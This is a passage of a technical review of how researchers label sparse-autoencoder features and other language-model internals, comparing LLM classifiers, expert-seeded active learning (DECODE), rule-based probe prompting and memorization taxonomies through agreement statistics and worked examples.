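WeightLens produces a list of words, and ordinary software then merges forms such as "run" and "running". The method uses no explainer model and no collection of texts. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that it matches or beats existing methods for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. Heap and colleagues also found such features in networks with random weights, so WeightLens works best on the features for which a good description is the weakest evidence that the network learned something.

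CircuitLens is designed for features that depend on context, where the cause of an activation may lie several words before the place the feature fires. It traces the activation back through the attention heads, keeps the tokens that contributed strongly, and hides the rest. It can also mark the output words that the feature influenced. The explainer model then has to describe only these tokens instead of searching the whole text for a pattern. CircuitLens also samples 100 texts from across the feature's activation range, which gives the explainer more varied evidence.

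The same tracing helps with multiple meanings. For each text, CircuitLens lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to the activation. It measures the similarity of two lists by dividing the number of items they share by the number of distinct items across the two. For example, {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} have a similarity of 2/4 = 0.5. Texts with similar lists form a cluster, and the explainer describes each cluster, then combines the descriptions into one. Because the clusters depend on how the network produced the activation, two texts on the same subject can fall into different clusters if different heads contributed.

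This is closer to labelling a mechanism than anything based on activations alone, but the tracing treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to a given word. It also describes the transcoder, which only approximates the original layer. CircuitLens still needs a language model to write the descriptions, and the researchers use another to judge them.

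## Language models that sort features into fixed categories

Free-text descriptions are hard to count, so in 2026 several groups returned to short taxonomies and used a language model to sort features into them. Researchers write a few definitions, the model reads the texts that activate each feature and picks a category, and people label a sample to check the result. The definitions in the prompt replace a seed set, so people have less labelling to do, but their check is the main evidence that the labels match human judgement.

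*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) investigates which SAE features best predict people's brain activity while they listen to stories. GPT-4 sorted features from GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B into five categories. Semantic features activate on tokens that share a meaning, syntactic features on tokens that share a grammatical role, and lexical features on tokens that share a surface form, such as the ending "-ment". Prediction features track how uncertain the model is about the next word, and "other" covers the remaining features.

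In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o sort features into four types by what triggers them: one word and its close relatives, a concept that different words can express, a role in context such as contrast or causation, or small tokens such as punctuation and numbers. The last type also includes noise.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that describes both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes in the output. A language model then classifies the relation between the two as equivalent (the same concept), shift (different concepts with a meaningful link) or break (no established link).

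Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, labelled a model's written reasoning rather than its internals, but their human check is the most informative of the four. Their model, Qwen3-8B, decides whether to speak in a group conversation. GPT-5 reads its reasoning and picks one of five reasons for speaking: correcting a fact, defining a concept, providing data, identifying a source, or synthesising and reframing the discussion.

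| Study | Items checked | Annotators | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 500 features | Two graduate students | 86%, kappa 0.81 | 79%, kappa 0.73 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 100 features | Number not given | Not reported | Category totals only |
| Liu and colleagues, type of relation | 40 features | Two of the authors | 70%, kappa 0.576 | Not reported |
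| Liu and colleagues, plausible or not | The same 40 | The same two | 92.5%, kappa 0.826 | 95% and 92.5% |
| Mendi and Bent | 120 reasoning texts | Two people | 38%, kappa 0.21 | 55% and 66%, kappa 0.42 and 0.53 |

### Matching totals and matching items

To check the trigger types, Zeng and colleagues compared how often people and GPT-4o used each one. Of the 100 features, people assigned 31, 42, 8 and 19 to the four types, and GPT-4o assigned 33, 38, 6 and 23. The paper cites the similar totals as evidence that GPT-4o's labels are reliable proxies for human judgement, but two labellers can have identical totals while disagreeing on every feature.

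Suppose a person and three models each sort the same 100 features into "word" and "meaning", and all four put 50 in each category.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and model both say "word" | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Person says "word", model says "meaning" | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Person says "meaning", model says "word" | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Person and model both say "meaning" | 50 | 25 | 0 |
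| Model's total for "word" | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Agreement | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Kappa | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Model A is always right, model B does no better than chance, and model C is always wrong, but comparing totals gives all three a perfect score.

The published totals for *ScopeSAE* are compatible with agreement on anywhere from 0% to 94% of individual features. Two labellers who assigned types at random in those proportions would agree on 31%. Actual agreement is probably well above 31%, because it is usually easy to see that a feature fires on "act", "acting" and "acted". Zeng and colleagues did compare scores for how clear each feature's pattern is, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 91% of the scores were identical. This is somewhat reassuring, but chance agreement is high because GPT-4o's average score for their features was 4.44, which is possible only if at least 72% of its scores are 4 or 5.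 A person and a model can also agree that a pattern is clear but disagree about its type.

Besides counting how common each type of feature is, Zeng and colleagues ask which layers each type comes from, which is a more demanding use of the labels. Their SAE learns from whichever layer matters most for predicting the next token. For features that respond to a role in context, 76% of the selected activations came from the shallowest third of the layers. If GPT-4o gave that label to only six features, as in the human check, one wrong label would affect about a sixth of the data behind this figure.

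Mendi and Bent's data contain a real case of matching totals without matching items.

| Reason for speaking | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providing data | 39 | 45 | 46 |
| Correcting a fact | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| Defining a concept | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| Synthesising or reframing | 16 | 36 | 34 |
| Identifying a source | 13 | 6 | 9 |
| None (not available to GPT-5) | 7 | 1 | 0 |

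The second annotator's totals are almost the same as GPT-5's, but the two disagreed on 41 of the 120 texts. Most of these disagreements cancel out in the totals. With the same totals, they could have agreed on as many as 116 texts instead of 79.

### GPT-4's categories against two students

Guo and colleagues published the full confusion matrix for one layer of GPT-2 XL, which shows where GPT-4 and people disagree. The sample contains 100 features from each of GPT-4's five categories. GPT-4 had classified each feature using the 20 tokens that activate it most, with five tokens of context around each.

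The paper gives 14% as the disagreement between the two students and, elsewhere, between people and GPT-4. The figure for the students fits the kappa of 0.81, but in the matrix people and GPT-4 differ on 107 of the 500 features, or 21%.

The paper also names semantic and prediction as the main pair of categories that get confused, but by its own count that pair makes up only 8% of the students' disagreements. In the matrix, it accounts for 6 of the 107 disagreements, while prediction and "other" account for 31. In total, 76 of the 107 involve "other". People and GPT-4 mostly differ over whether a feature has a pattern at all, and rarely mistake one named category for another.

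This matters for the counts because the "other" category is small. Guo and colleagues sampled features by GPT-4's label, so the matrix gives the chance that people would accept or change each label. Multiplying these chances by the share of the whole layer that GPT-4 put in each category estimates the shares people would have found.

| Category | Labels people kept, of 100 | Labels people changed to "other" | GPT-4's share of the layer | Estimated human share |
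|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 82 | 9 | 41% | 36% |
| Syntactic | 86 | 8 | 22% | 22% |
| Lexical | 84 | 7 | 11% | 12% |
| Prediction | 79 | 14 | 18% | 17% |
| Other | 62 | – | 8% | 14% |

By this estimate, GPT-4 understates the share of features without a clear pattern by almost half. The share of semantic features drops by 5 points, and the other shares hardly change.

The prediction category is hard to judge by reading examples. A feature belongs there if its activity has a correlation above 0.5 with the model's uncertainty about the next word, and nobody can see a correlation in 20 snippets of text. One feature that Guo and colleagues call borderline fires on "never", "suddenly", "rarely" and "surprisingly". A reader can't tell whether it represents the idea of the unexpected or tracks the model's own uncertainty. For this category, checking the correlation would be a better test than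 asking two students. The cutoff is also arbitrary. Lowering it to 0.3 raises the category's share from 18% to 24%, and raising it to 0.7 cuts the share to 11%.

Guo and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus relabel 200 features with the same prompt. Its labels agreed with GPT-4's at a kappa of 0.84, above the 0.73 between GPT-4 and people. For lexical features, the kappa was 0.93 between the models and 0.80 between GPT-4 and people. The two models seem to share labeling tendencies that people don't have, so their agreement can't replace a human check. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models can't rule out a shared blind spot. In Liu and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-5.6-Sol matched the pass decisions of the original judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 80% of the time, while the two human annotators matched them more than 92% of the time on a smaller sample.

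The main conclusion about the brain probably holds despite these errors. Semantic features alone predicted brain activity with a correlation of 0.285, against 0.304 for all features together, and their unique contribution was more than four times that of syntactic features. When Guo and colleagues changed 20% of the labels at random, semantic features still ranked first. Random changes are a milder test than systematic errors, but the lead of semantic features is large.

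The paper also divides the semantic features into subcategories such as emotion, social content and space, and finds that these match different brain regions roughly as earlier neuroscience would predict. This is the paper's more novel claim, but it is less secure because the agreement figures cover only the five main categories, not the subcategories.

### Relations between what a feature reads and what it promotes

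Liu and colleagues ask for a harder judgement, because the labeller has to compare two descriptions. They applied their three relations to 215 Gemma-2-2B features for which the agent had found well-supported descriptions of both input and output. They used a language model and their own review to classify 64% as shift, 29% as equivalent and 7% as break. They conclude that a description of what activates a feature often misses what the feature does to the output.

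Their examples show that the categories can be hard to tell apart. One feature responds to building materials and promotes "mortar", "limestone" and "blocks", which counts as equivalent. Another responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia", which counts as a shift. Both features go from a general subject to particular examples of it, so a reasonable annotator could give them the same label.

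Two authors labelled 40 features without seeing the system's scores or each other's answers, and they agreed on the relation for 28. The kappa of 0.576 implies that they would have agreed on 29% by chance. If two people use three labels at the same rates, chance agreement is at least 33%, so these two must have used the labels at different rates. The published figures are possible only if at least 11 of the 12 disagreements were of the same kind, such as one author choosing "shift" where the other chose "equivalent". One author would then have used a certain label for about half of the features, and the other would have used it for about a fifth.

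So the two authors probably understood one boundary differently, and each applied their own version consistently. A clearer definition might fix that. If they disagreed about the boundary between equivalent and shift, the finding that 71% of features are not equivalent depends heavily on which author's interpretation the classifier follows. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the classifier's relation labels matched either author's.

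The same two people agreed much better on whether the agent's account of how input and output were linked was plausible, with a kappa of 0.826. The sample made this question easier because it was chosen to include features with low, middle and high scores, and clear failures are easy to agree on. Both kappas are imprecise because there were only 40 features. The 95% intervals are roughly 0.64 to 1 for plausibility and 0.38 to 0.78 for the relation. The annotators were also authors of the study and had presumably discussed the definitions at length, so outsiders might well agree less.

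The share of breaks is hard to trust for another reason. Before classification, the agent has up to ten rounds to revise its account of the link, and the classifier reads that account and its score. With that many attempts, the agent will often find a connection. For instance, one feature responds to "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". Liu and colleagues list it as a shift, reasoning that isolation evokes negative feelings. Running the same procedure on randomly paired inputs and outputs would show how often the agent finds a link where there is none.

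### What low agreement between people means

In *Why2Speak*, the two annotators agreed on only 46 of the 120 texts. The option "none" explained little of the disagreement, since excluding the items that either annotator marked "none" raised the kappa between them only from 0.21 to 0.23. The same exclusion raised the kappa between the first annotator and the classifier, GPT-5, from 0.42 to 0.46. The classifier agreed with each annotator better than the annotators agreed with each other, as MILAN did with its annotators.

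This does not show that GPT-5 is better than people at the task. Low agreement between the annotators limits what any score can show, because a classifier can match at most one of them when their labels differ. These two differed on 74 texts, so even the best possible classifier would match them only 69% of the time on average. GPT-5's average of 60% looks poor out of 100% but fairly good given that limit. Its score also depends on which annotator is treated as correct, since it matched one 55% of the time and the other 66%.

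Mendi and Bent conclude that people can't apply the five categories reliably, and that the remaining disagreement with GPT-5 comes from unclear category boundaries rather than classifier mistakes. The first conclusion is reasonable, at least for these definitions and these two annotators. The data don't establish the second. On five texts the annotators agreed with each other and GPT-5 chose a different category, and on another 11 all three gave different answers. Some of these could be errors by GPT-5.

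They also argue that an automatic labeller can't be more reliable than the scheme it applies. That is true if the categories are unclear. If the categories are sound and the annotators were careless, the classifier could be more accurate than either of them, as in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation with random errors. The *Why2Speak* figures are even consistent with GPT-5 always being right. The annotators would then be right on 55% and 66% of the texts, and if their mistakes were independent, both would be right on about 43 texts. Both matched GPT-5 on 41. But the same counts could arise if many texts give several reasons and GPT-5 tends to pick the most prominent one.

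It would help to have the annotators discuss their disagreements, rewrite the definitions, and label a fresh sample, since more labels of the same kind wouldn't settle this. If agreement then rose sharply, the categories were probably sound and the instructions were the problem. If it stayed near 0.2, the researchers should merge categories or allow more than one label per text. The most common confusion, with 13 texts, was between providing data and synthesising, and a speaker can easily do both in one remark.

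In the meantime, the labels support only cautious comparisons. Mendi and Bent used them to test whether further training makes the model's stated reason match the actual gap in the conversation more often. The match rate rose from 38% to 43% with one training method and to 47% with another. They warn that small differences are within the annotation noise, and that only the comparison between versions of the model is meaningful, since GPT-5 labelled them all the same way. That comparison still assumes that GPT-5 makes the same errors on every version's reasoning, and Fiedler's results give reason to doubt this.

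Across these studies, people agreed most about the form of the texts that activate a feature, less about how two concepts relate, and least about a speaker's reasons. The annotators and materials differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the order is plausible because people can see formal features such as relative pronouns in the text, while they have to infer a speaker's reasons.

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's SAE features into 270 clusters, called parcels, according to how the features respond across many tasks, and described each parcel's function. They then paired parcels from different models and classified the functions of each pair as identical, partially similar or different. Matched pairs were much more likely than random pairs to be identical or partially similar. The random pairs are a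 valuable control because a labeller who calls functions similar too readily will do so for both groups. Combining "identical" and "partially similar" also avoids relying on the distinction between them, which is probably the hardest to make, but it supports only a weaker claim about what the models share.

Sun and colleagues also tested the descriptions with a method that relies less on agreement about labels. They changed the activity of individual parcels and found that the model's output tended to shift in the direction expected from the assigned function. Two annotators don't have to word a description the same way for a parcel to pass this test, and their accepting a description doesn't guarantee that the parcel will pass.

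## Experts label some features and software labels the rest: DECODE

In DECODE, an interactive system by Kim and colleagues, people do more of the work than when a language model sorts the features and they only have to check a sample. An expert labels about 140 to 170 items in two hours, and a classifier trained on those labels sorts the rest of the 16,384 features. The features come from an SAE on layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google.

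The categories help diagnose problems in automated interpretation, in which one language model describes a feature and another scores the description. A low score can mean that the description is bad or that the feature has no clear meaning. Researchers need to know which, because a better prompt might fix a bad description, but only a better SAE can fix an unclear feature.

### Five diagnoses

The examples for the last three categories are invented.

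| Category | What the expert finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary line | Feature 13143 fires on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature, 13256 |
| Well-explained | The descriptions fit the texts that activate the feature | Feature 10361 fires where something is missing, including in phrases like "citation omitted", and the explainers agree on "missing" |
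| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a shared surface pattern | A feature fires on "payment", "shipment" and "judgment", and the explainers write "business and law" |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic, domain or tone | A feature fires on "cell" only in texts about prisons, and the explainers write "the word 'cell'" |
| Noisy activation | The texts have nothing in common | A feature fires on "purple", on a closing bracket and on "therefore" |

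Incoherent splitting and noisy activation are faults of the SAE, while the two "missed" categories are faults of the explainer. Noisy activation is also partly a catch-all category, since a feature with two clear meanings could easily look noisy to someone searching for a single meaning. Kim and colleagues note that polysemantic features may deserve their own category.

### Three stages

For each feature, the expert sees texts drawn evenly from four levels of activation strength, along with descriptions by three language models, the explainers. Each description has three scores for how well it separates activating texts or tokens from others. To measure how far the explainers agree, the software splits their descriptions into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. A phrase counts fully if all three explainers have one like it, half if two do, and not at all if only one does. For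 example, if each explainer writes two phrases and the only one they share is "missing", the agreement is 0.5.

The expert then works through three stages, each with its own classifier.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do two similar features split a concept arbitrarily? | Do the descriptions fit? | What went wrong? |
| Item to label | A pair of features | A feature | A feature |
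| Default rule before labelling | Features with a similarity below 0.40 pass as sound | Features with an average score below 0.35 count as badly described | None |
| Classifier's inputs | 8 numbers: activation statistics and the similarity of the pair | 11 numbers: scores, agreement of the explainers, activation statistics | The same 11 |
| Safe default for leftover items | Sound | Badly described | None |

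Only features that pass stage 1 reach stage 2, and only those judged badly described in stage 2 reach stage 3. There the expert chooses among missed syntax, missed context and noisy activation, or overrules the stage 2 judgment and marks the feature as well-explained. One expert overruled it for feature 10361. The expert read the explainers' phrase "missing" first, searched the texts for that pattern, found few matches and rejected the description, but then noticed the paraphrases in stage 3. The same expert reversed two other labels in this way. The other two experts read the texts before the descriptions and made no such reversals.

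### Choosing what to label and spreading the labels

The classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary between two categories so as to leave the widest possible gap between their labelled examples. In the simplest case, the boundary is flat and an item with input numbers x has the signed distance

s(x) = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖

where training sets w and b. The sign of s(x) gives the category, and a value near zero means that the classifier is unsure. For the three categories of stage 3, the software trains one SVM for each pair of categories and combines their votes.

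The expert can choose any item, but the software recommends some, and its criterion changes as labels accumulate:

1. It sorts the items into 20 clusters (30 in stage 3) by their input numbers and recommends the most typical item of each.
2. It recommends the items closest to the boundary.
3. It trains two other kinds of classifier on the same labels and recommends items on which the SVM is confident but outvoted.

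The order follows *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022), which found that typical examples are better to label when labels are few, and uncertain ones when labels are plentiful. A classifier trained on a handful of labels doesn't yet give reliable uncertainty estimates. Lewis and Gale proposed labelling the most uncertain items in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (1994), but warned that finding a rare class may take a long time without a reasonable initial classifier.

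An expert who can't decide on an item marks it "unsure", which keeps it out of the training data, but it still gets a category in the end. The expert sets a confidence threshold, and the software labels every item beyond it. For the remaining items, the expert can accept whichever side of the boundary they fall on or, in the first two stages, apply the safe default. The final counts therefore have no "unsure" category and give borderline guesses the same weight as clear cases.

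The classifier also trains on extended labels, each with a weight of 0.2. In stage 1, two of the experts labelled 59 pairs by hand, so 300 extended labels would outweigh the hand labels. The experts used a chart of how many predictions change after each new label to judge when the classifier had stabilized. But a classifier can stabilize on a wrong boundary, especially once it trains on its own output.

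### How much rests on each hand label

Three experts each used DECODE in a single session. The table shows how many features each expert put into a final category by hand, the total after automatic labelling, and the number of extended labels per hand label.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 26 → 57 (1.2) | 16 → 18 (0.1) | 14 → 42 (2) |
| Well-explained | 41 → 8,403 (204) | 40 → 7,567 (188) | 61 → 7,319 (119) |
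| Missed syntax | 3 → 70 (22) | 6 → 1,187 (197) | 4 → 820 (204) |
| Missed context | 2 → 731 (365) | 3 → 243 (80) | 2 → 590 (294) |
| Noisy activation | 16 → 7,123 (444) | 20 → 7,369 (367) | 25 → 7,613 (304) |
| All | 88 → 16,384 (185) | 85 → 16,384 (192) | 106 → 16,384 (154) |

The ratios are only a rough guide, because labels from the other categories and the default rules also affect each total. But they show how few expert labels the classifier has to learn from in the rare categories. Two of the experts labelled just two features as missed context, the minimum that the stage 3 classifier needs before it can train. For incoherent splitting, by contrast, the classifier added only two features to Expert 2's 16, and the total of 18 was still fewer than Expert 1 had found by hand.

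The experts' totals are broadly similar, with between 45% and 51% of features well-explained and noisy activation by far the most common failure. But they differ on the explainers' mistakes. Expert 1's classifier found ten times as many cases of missed context as of missed syntax, while Expert 2's found five times as many cases of missed syntax as of missed context.

Even the three experts' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate studies would be, because they all worked with the same scores, classifier inputs and default rules. Kim and colleagues set the stage 2 threshold at 0.35 partly because it splits features roughly evenly between well described and badly described. If the experts kept that default, it pushed all three towards an even split before they labelled anything.

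### Testing the extended labels

In these case studies, no expert labelled randomly chosen features for comparison or worked without the interface, so we can't tell whether the recommendations improved the classifier. Kim and colleagues did test the labels. One of the researchers relabelled the 233 features that at least one expert had put in a final category by hand, without seeing the experts' answers. Claude Opus 4.8 also labelled these features, and the researcher consulted its reasons before settling on a final label. Kim and colleagues did not test against hand labels held back from each expert's own session.

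For each expert, this reference set includes 127 to 148 features that only the other experts had put in a final category by hand. These features are a held-out test of that expert's classifier, although the test uses another person's standard. The scores are macro-F1.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Extended labels | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
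| Both together | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The extended labels score barely above chance. With five categories, a labeller whose choices are unrelated to the truth gets a macro-F1 of at most about 0.20. If a category covers a share p of the items and the labeller uses it at a rate g, precision is about p and recall about g, so F1 is about 2pg / (p + g), which is never more than the average of p and g. Those averages add up to 1 over the five categories, so their mean is 0.20.

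The labels may still be useful for the two large categories, well-explained and noisy features. Only 27 of the 233 features belong to the two "missed" categories, yet these count for 40% of the macro-F1. A classifier with an F1 of 0.6 on each of the large categories and 0 on the others would have a macro-F1 of 0.24. Kim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to identify the most common failure but unreliable for telling missed syntax from missed context.

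DECODE's baseline, which uses fixed score thresholds and no human labels, reached 0.36, close to the experts' combined scores. But it recognised only 10% of the noisy features and called 58% of them well-explained, while the experts' sessions recognised 67% to 87%. This gives the experts' sessions a real advantage for someone who wants to keep only trustworthy features, though their figures mix hand labels with ones assigned by software.

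Pooling the three experts' labels raised the score to 0.62. Every feature in the reference set has a hand label from at least one expert, so the score is no evidence for the extended labels of the other 16,151 features.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the reference set is harder than average because the software steers experts towards ambiguous features. That is plausible, and the extended labels may well be better on features outside that set, but there is no way to know how much better without a random sample.

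The classifier probably also scores low because it has to reproduce the experts' decisions from evidence they mostly ignored. The experts judged features by reading texts, but the classifier gets only summary numbers, many of them based on the descriptions' scores. Two experts said these scores had little or no influence on them, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgement as a result. None of the classifier's 11 inputs records whether the texts share a word ending or a topic, which separates missed syntax from missed context.

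*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) extended labels in a similar way and had the opposite problem. Annotators inspected 45 SAE features from each of seven robot-control models and sorted them into memorized features (tied to a few specific episodes), reactive ones (tied to what is happening now) and predictive ones (tied to what happens next). A simple classifier then labelled all the other active features from seven statistics. On one of the two benchmarks, it reached a cross-validated macro-F1 of 0.859. But the annotators had looked at the same seven statistics, and the definition of "predictive" refers to some of them, so the classifier was partly relearning the annotators' own rule. Its 222 training examples also left out 93 of the 315 inspected features, nearly all of them borderline or unclear, so the 0.859 measures performance on clear cases.

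Agreement between DECODE's experts was moderate, with kappas from 0.48 to 0.66. Judging by the counts of hand-labelled features, the three pairs of experts had only 16, 18 and 25 features in common. If the kappas come from these shared features, each has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.25 to 0.35. The experts differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well-explained instead of noisy. These are the two largest categories, so a slightly stricter expert could change thousands of the software's labels.

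### Why the labelled features don't represent the rest

Active selection makes the seed set unrepresentative of the population. Incoherent splitting accounted for 13% to 30% of the features that the experts put in a final category by hand, but less than 0.4% of the final totals. Noisy activation accounted for 18% to 24% of the features categorized by hand and 43% to 46% of the totals. The experts' choices add to the skew. One expert saw the distribution of categories on the screen and decided to look for more cases of missed context.

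Selecting which examples to label can skew the sample in any direction, depending on where the classifier's boundary lies. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a tool that sorts job applicants' CVs, simulated always labelling the most uncertain CV. With budgets of 12 to 120 labels, 82% of the chosen CVs were irrelevant to the job, and only one was top-tier.

Researchers can correct such a skew if they know each feature's chance of being selected. In this invented example, they label half of the hard features but only one in 18 easy ones.

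| | Hard | Easy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Truly noisy | 40 | 90 | 130 (13%) |
| Labelled by hand | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Noisy among those | 20 | 5 | 25 (25%) |
| Weight per label | 2 | 18 | |
| Weighted noisy count | 40 | 90 | 130 (13%) |

The raw share of 25% is nearly double the true share of 13%, but weighting each label by one over its chance of selection recovers the true share. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, prove that weights of this kind, adjusted for choosing items one after another, remove the bias in estimating a classifier's average error from actively chosen items. This requires every item to have some chance of selection. DECODE recommends items from a ranked list, so most features have no known chance of being chosen, and their weights can't be calculated. An easy fix, which Farquhar and colleagues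 suggest, is to occasionally pick a random item instead of the top-ranked one.

*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) goes a step further and combines such labels with the classifier's predictions. Let f be 1 if the classifier puts a feature in the category and 0 otherwise, let y be the human label in the same form, and let π be the feature's chance of selection. The estimated share is the average over all n features of the prediction plus a correction:

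share = (1/n) Σ [ f + (y − f) × (1/π if a person labelled the feature, otherwise 0) ]

A poor classifier makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. DECODE's totals, by contrast, are counts of the classifier's predictions. Correcting them for the classifier's errors would require error rates from a representative sample. One could make this correction for BERT's attention maps, but DECODE's reference set isn't a representative sample.

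One expert suggested checking the automatic labels by showing users some randomly chosen features afterwards. The experts took about a minute per feature in the later stages, so labelling 200 random features would take three or four hours and would measure the share of noisy features to within about 7 percentage points.

### Probe prompting

People can also leave the labelling to fixed rules. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group the features in an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced a model's answer to one prompt. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model proposes concepts such as Dallas, Texas and capital, and a person only needs to vet the list. The language model then writes four or five short test prompts about the concepts, and software records where in these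 prompts each feature is most active.

The software goes through these rules in order and applies the first that fits:

1. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the test prompts, and on no other word, detects that word.
2. A feature from layer 7 or later that reliably peaks on function words such as "is" promotes the content word next to them, and gets a name like "Say (Austin)".
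3. A feature that is active across much of the text represents a relationship.
4. Most of the others represent a broader concept.

Features with the same role and name form a group. The software sets aside features that fit no rule, but the fourth rule is close to a catch-all, because it accepts any feature that meets one of three loose conditions. Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds on pilot examples and didn't test how much the results depend on them. Still, anyone can trace a label to the rule that produced it, which isn't possible with DECODE's SVM.

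They also tested the groups by intervening on the model. To change an answer from one state's capital to another's, they suppressed the groups for the first state and amplified those for the second. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. In three other domains, the success rate ranged from 19% (painters) to 78% (authors), and never exceeded 8% for random features. These results are much stronger evidence than a match with human labels, but they support the features' names more than their roles. The swap shows that the features named "Texas" carry information about Texas, but it would work equally well if the rules had confused features that detect a word with features that promote it.

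For the Dallas prompt, people had already grouped the features by hand. With Texas as the target, the automatic groups changed the answer for 40 of 49 other states and the human groups for 38. The human groups used only 21 features, while the automatic method sorted 458.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, drop the human vetting too. GPT-5 mini describes each feature and then groups the descriptions. The paper compares these groups with human ones on 15 graphs that people had annotated. Given a group's summary, a language model picked out the texts that activate the group's features about equally well for both kinds of group (82%). It picked out a member's description more often for the automatic groups (81%) than for the human ones (67%), but GPT-5 mini had formed the automatic groups from those descriptions. On 100 questions about capitals, the method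 found a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times, and suppressing that group made the right answer less likely. On arithmetic, its groups were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier research had found.

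## Testing a taxonomy of memorization with classifiers

In most of the cases so far, researchers took the categories as given and used the score to measure how good the classifier was. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, used the score to judge the categories instead. They trained small image classifiers under 54 different taxonomies of texts that a language model repeats word for word from its training data. They reasoned that if the categories mark real differences in how the network works, a classifier given the network's attention as input should be able to tell them apart.

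### Recite, reconstruct, recollect

The taxonomy being tested comes from *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024). It covers the Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, is public. A text counts as memorized if the model, given the text's first 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly when it always chooses the most likely next token. The shares below are for the largest model, Pythia 12B, and are calculated from the published counts.

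| Category | Rule | Example | Share of memorized texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recite | More than five copies in the training data | Bible verses, software licences | 83.7% |
| Reconstruct | Few copies, but a repeating or counting template | "181 182 183 184" | 2.9% |
| Recollect | Everything else | A paragraph on child custody with two copies | 13.3% |

People designed the categories, but software assigns texts to them, so there is no annotator disagreement to measure. The rules can still miss cases their designers meant to cover. One published example of Recollect, the catch-all category, is code that defines "mode_custom_5" and then "mode_custom_6", which a reader would call a counting template. Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that much of the code in this category follows templates their rules don't cover.

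Whether a sequence counts as memorized is also a little unstable. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences they drew from the public list of memorized texts that all these studies use. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

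The percentages that Prashanth and colleagues give for the fully trained 12B model don't match their counts. They report that the share of reconstruction rose suddenly late in training, from 3.0% to 4.1%, and speculate that the model had a breakthrough in generalizing complex templates. Based on their counts, the share actually fell slightly, from 3.0% to 2.9%.

They also tested the taxonomy themselves by training a separate logistic regression for each category. They argue that categories reflect natural kinds if different factors predict memorization in each. Together, the separate regressions predicted memorization better than a single regression did, except on rare, untemplated texts, where precision was low. Extra copies made memorization more likely for those rare texts, but hardly mattered for texts that already had more than five copies. However, a single kind of memorization could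 also produce this difference if its probability rises steeply over the first few copies and then levels off. Splitting that curve at five copies would give a steep slope below the cutoff and a flat one above it.

### Scoring 54 taxonomies

Pythia 12B has 36 layers of 40 heads, so each 64-token text produces 1,440 attention maps. Dentan and colleagues reduced these to one map per layer by taking, for each pair of tokens, either the highest or the average weight across the heads. A network with two convolutional layers then takes the 36 maps as input channels, like the colour channels of an image. The labels depend only on the text and the training data, unlike the labels for BERT's maps, which people assigned by hand.

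The researchers built the taxonomies from a few yes-or-no questions: whether a text has more than 5, 50 or 1,000 copies, whether it follows a template, whether it is source code, and whether its second half overlaps heavily with its first. Combining these gave 27 taxonomies with four classes and 27 with three, always including a class for texts that the model had not memorized. For each taxonomy, they sampled 4,000 training items and 2,000 test items per class, and trained eight networks on each of three models (Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B). They kept the training short so that only conspicuous differences would count.

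They ranked the taxonomies by the F1 score of the worst class, so that one failing class could not hide behind several good ones. Guessing is right more often with three classes than with four, so they also rescaled the scores:

corrected score = (F1 − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the original taxonomy, this gives (0.647 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.53.

| Classes, besides "not memorized" | Worst F1 | Mean F1 | Chance | Corrected worst F1 |
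|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recite, reconstruct, recollect | 64.7% | 79.6% | 25% | 53% |
| At most 50 copies, source code, others (best with four classes) | 72.8% | 77.9% | 25% | 64% |
| Guess, recall (best with three classes) | 89.0% | 89.9% | 33.3% | 84% |

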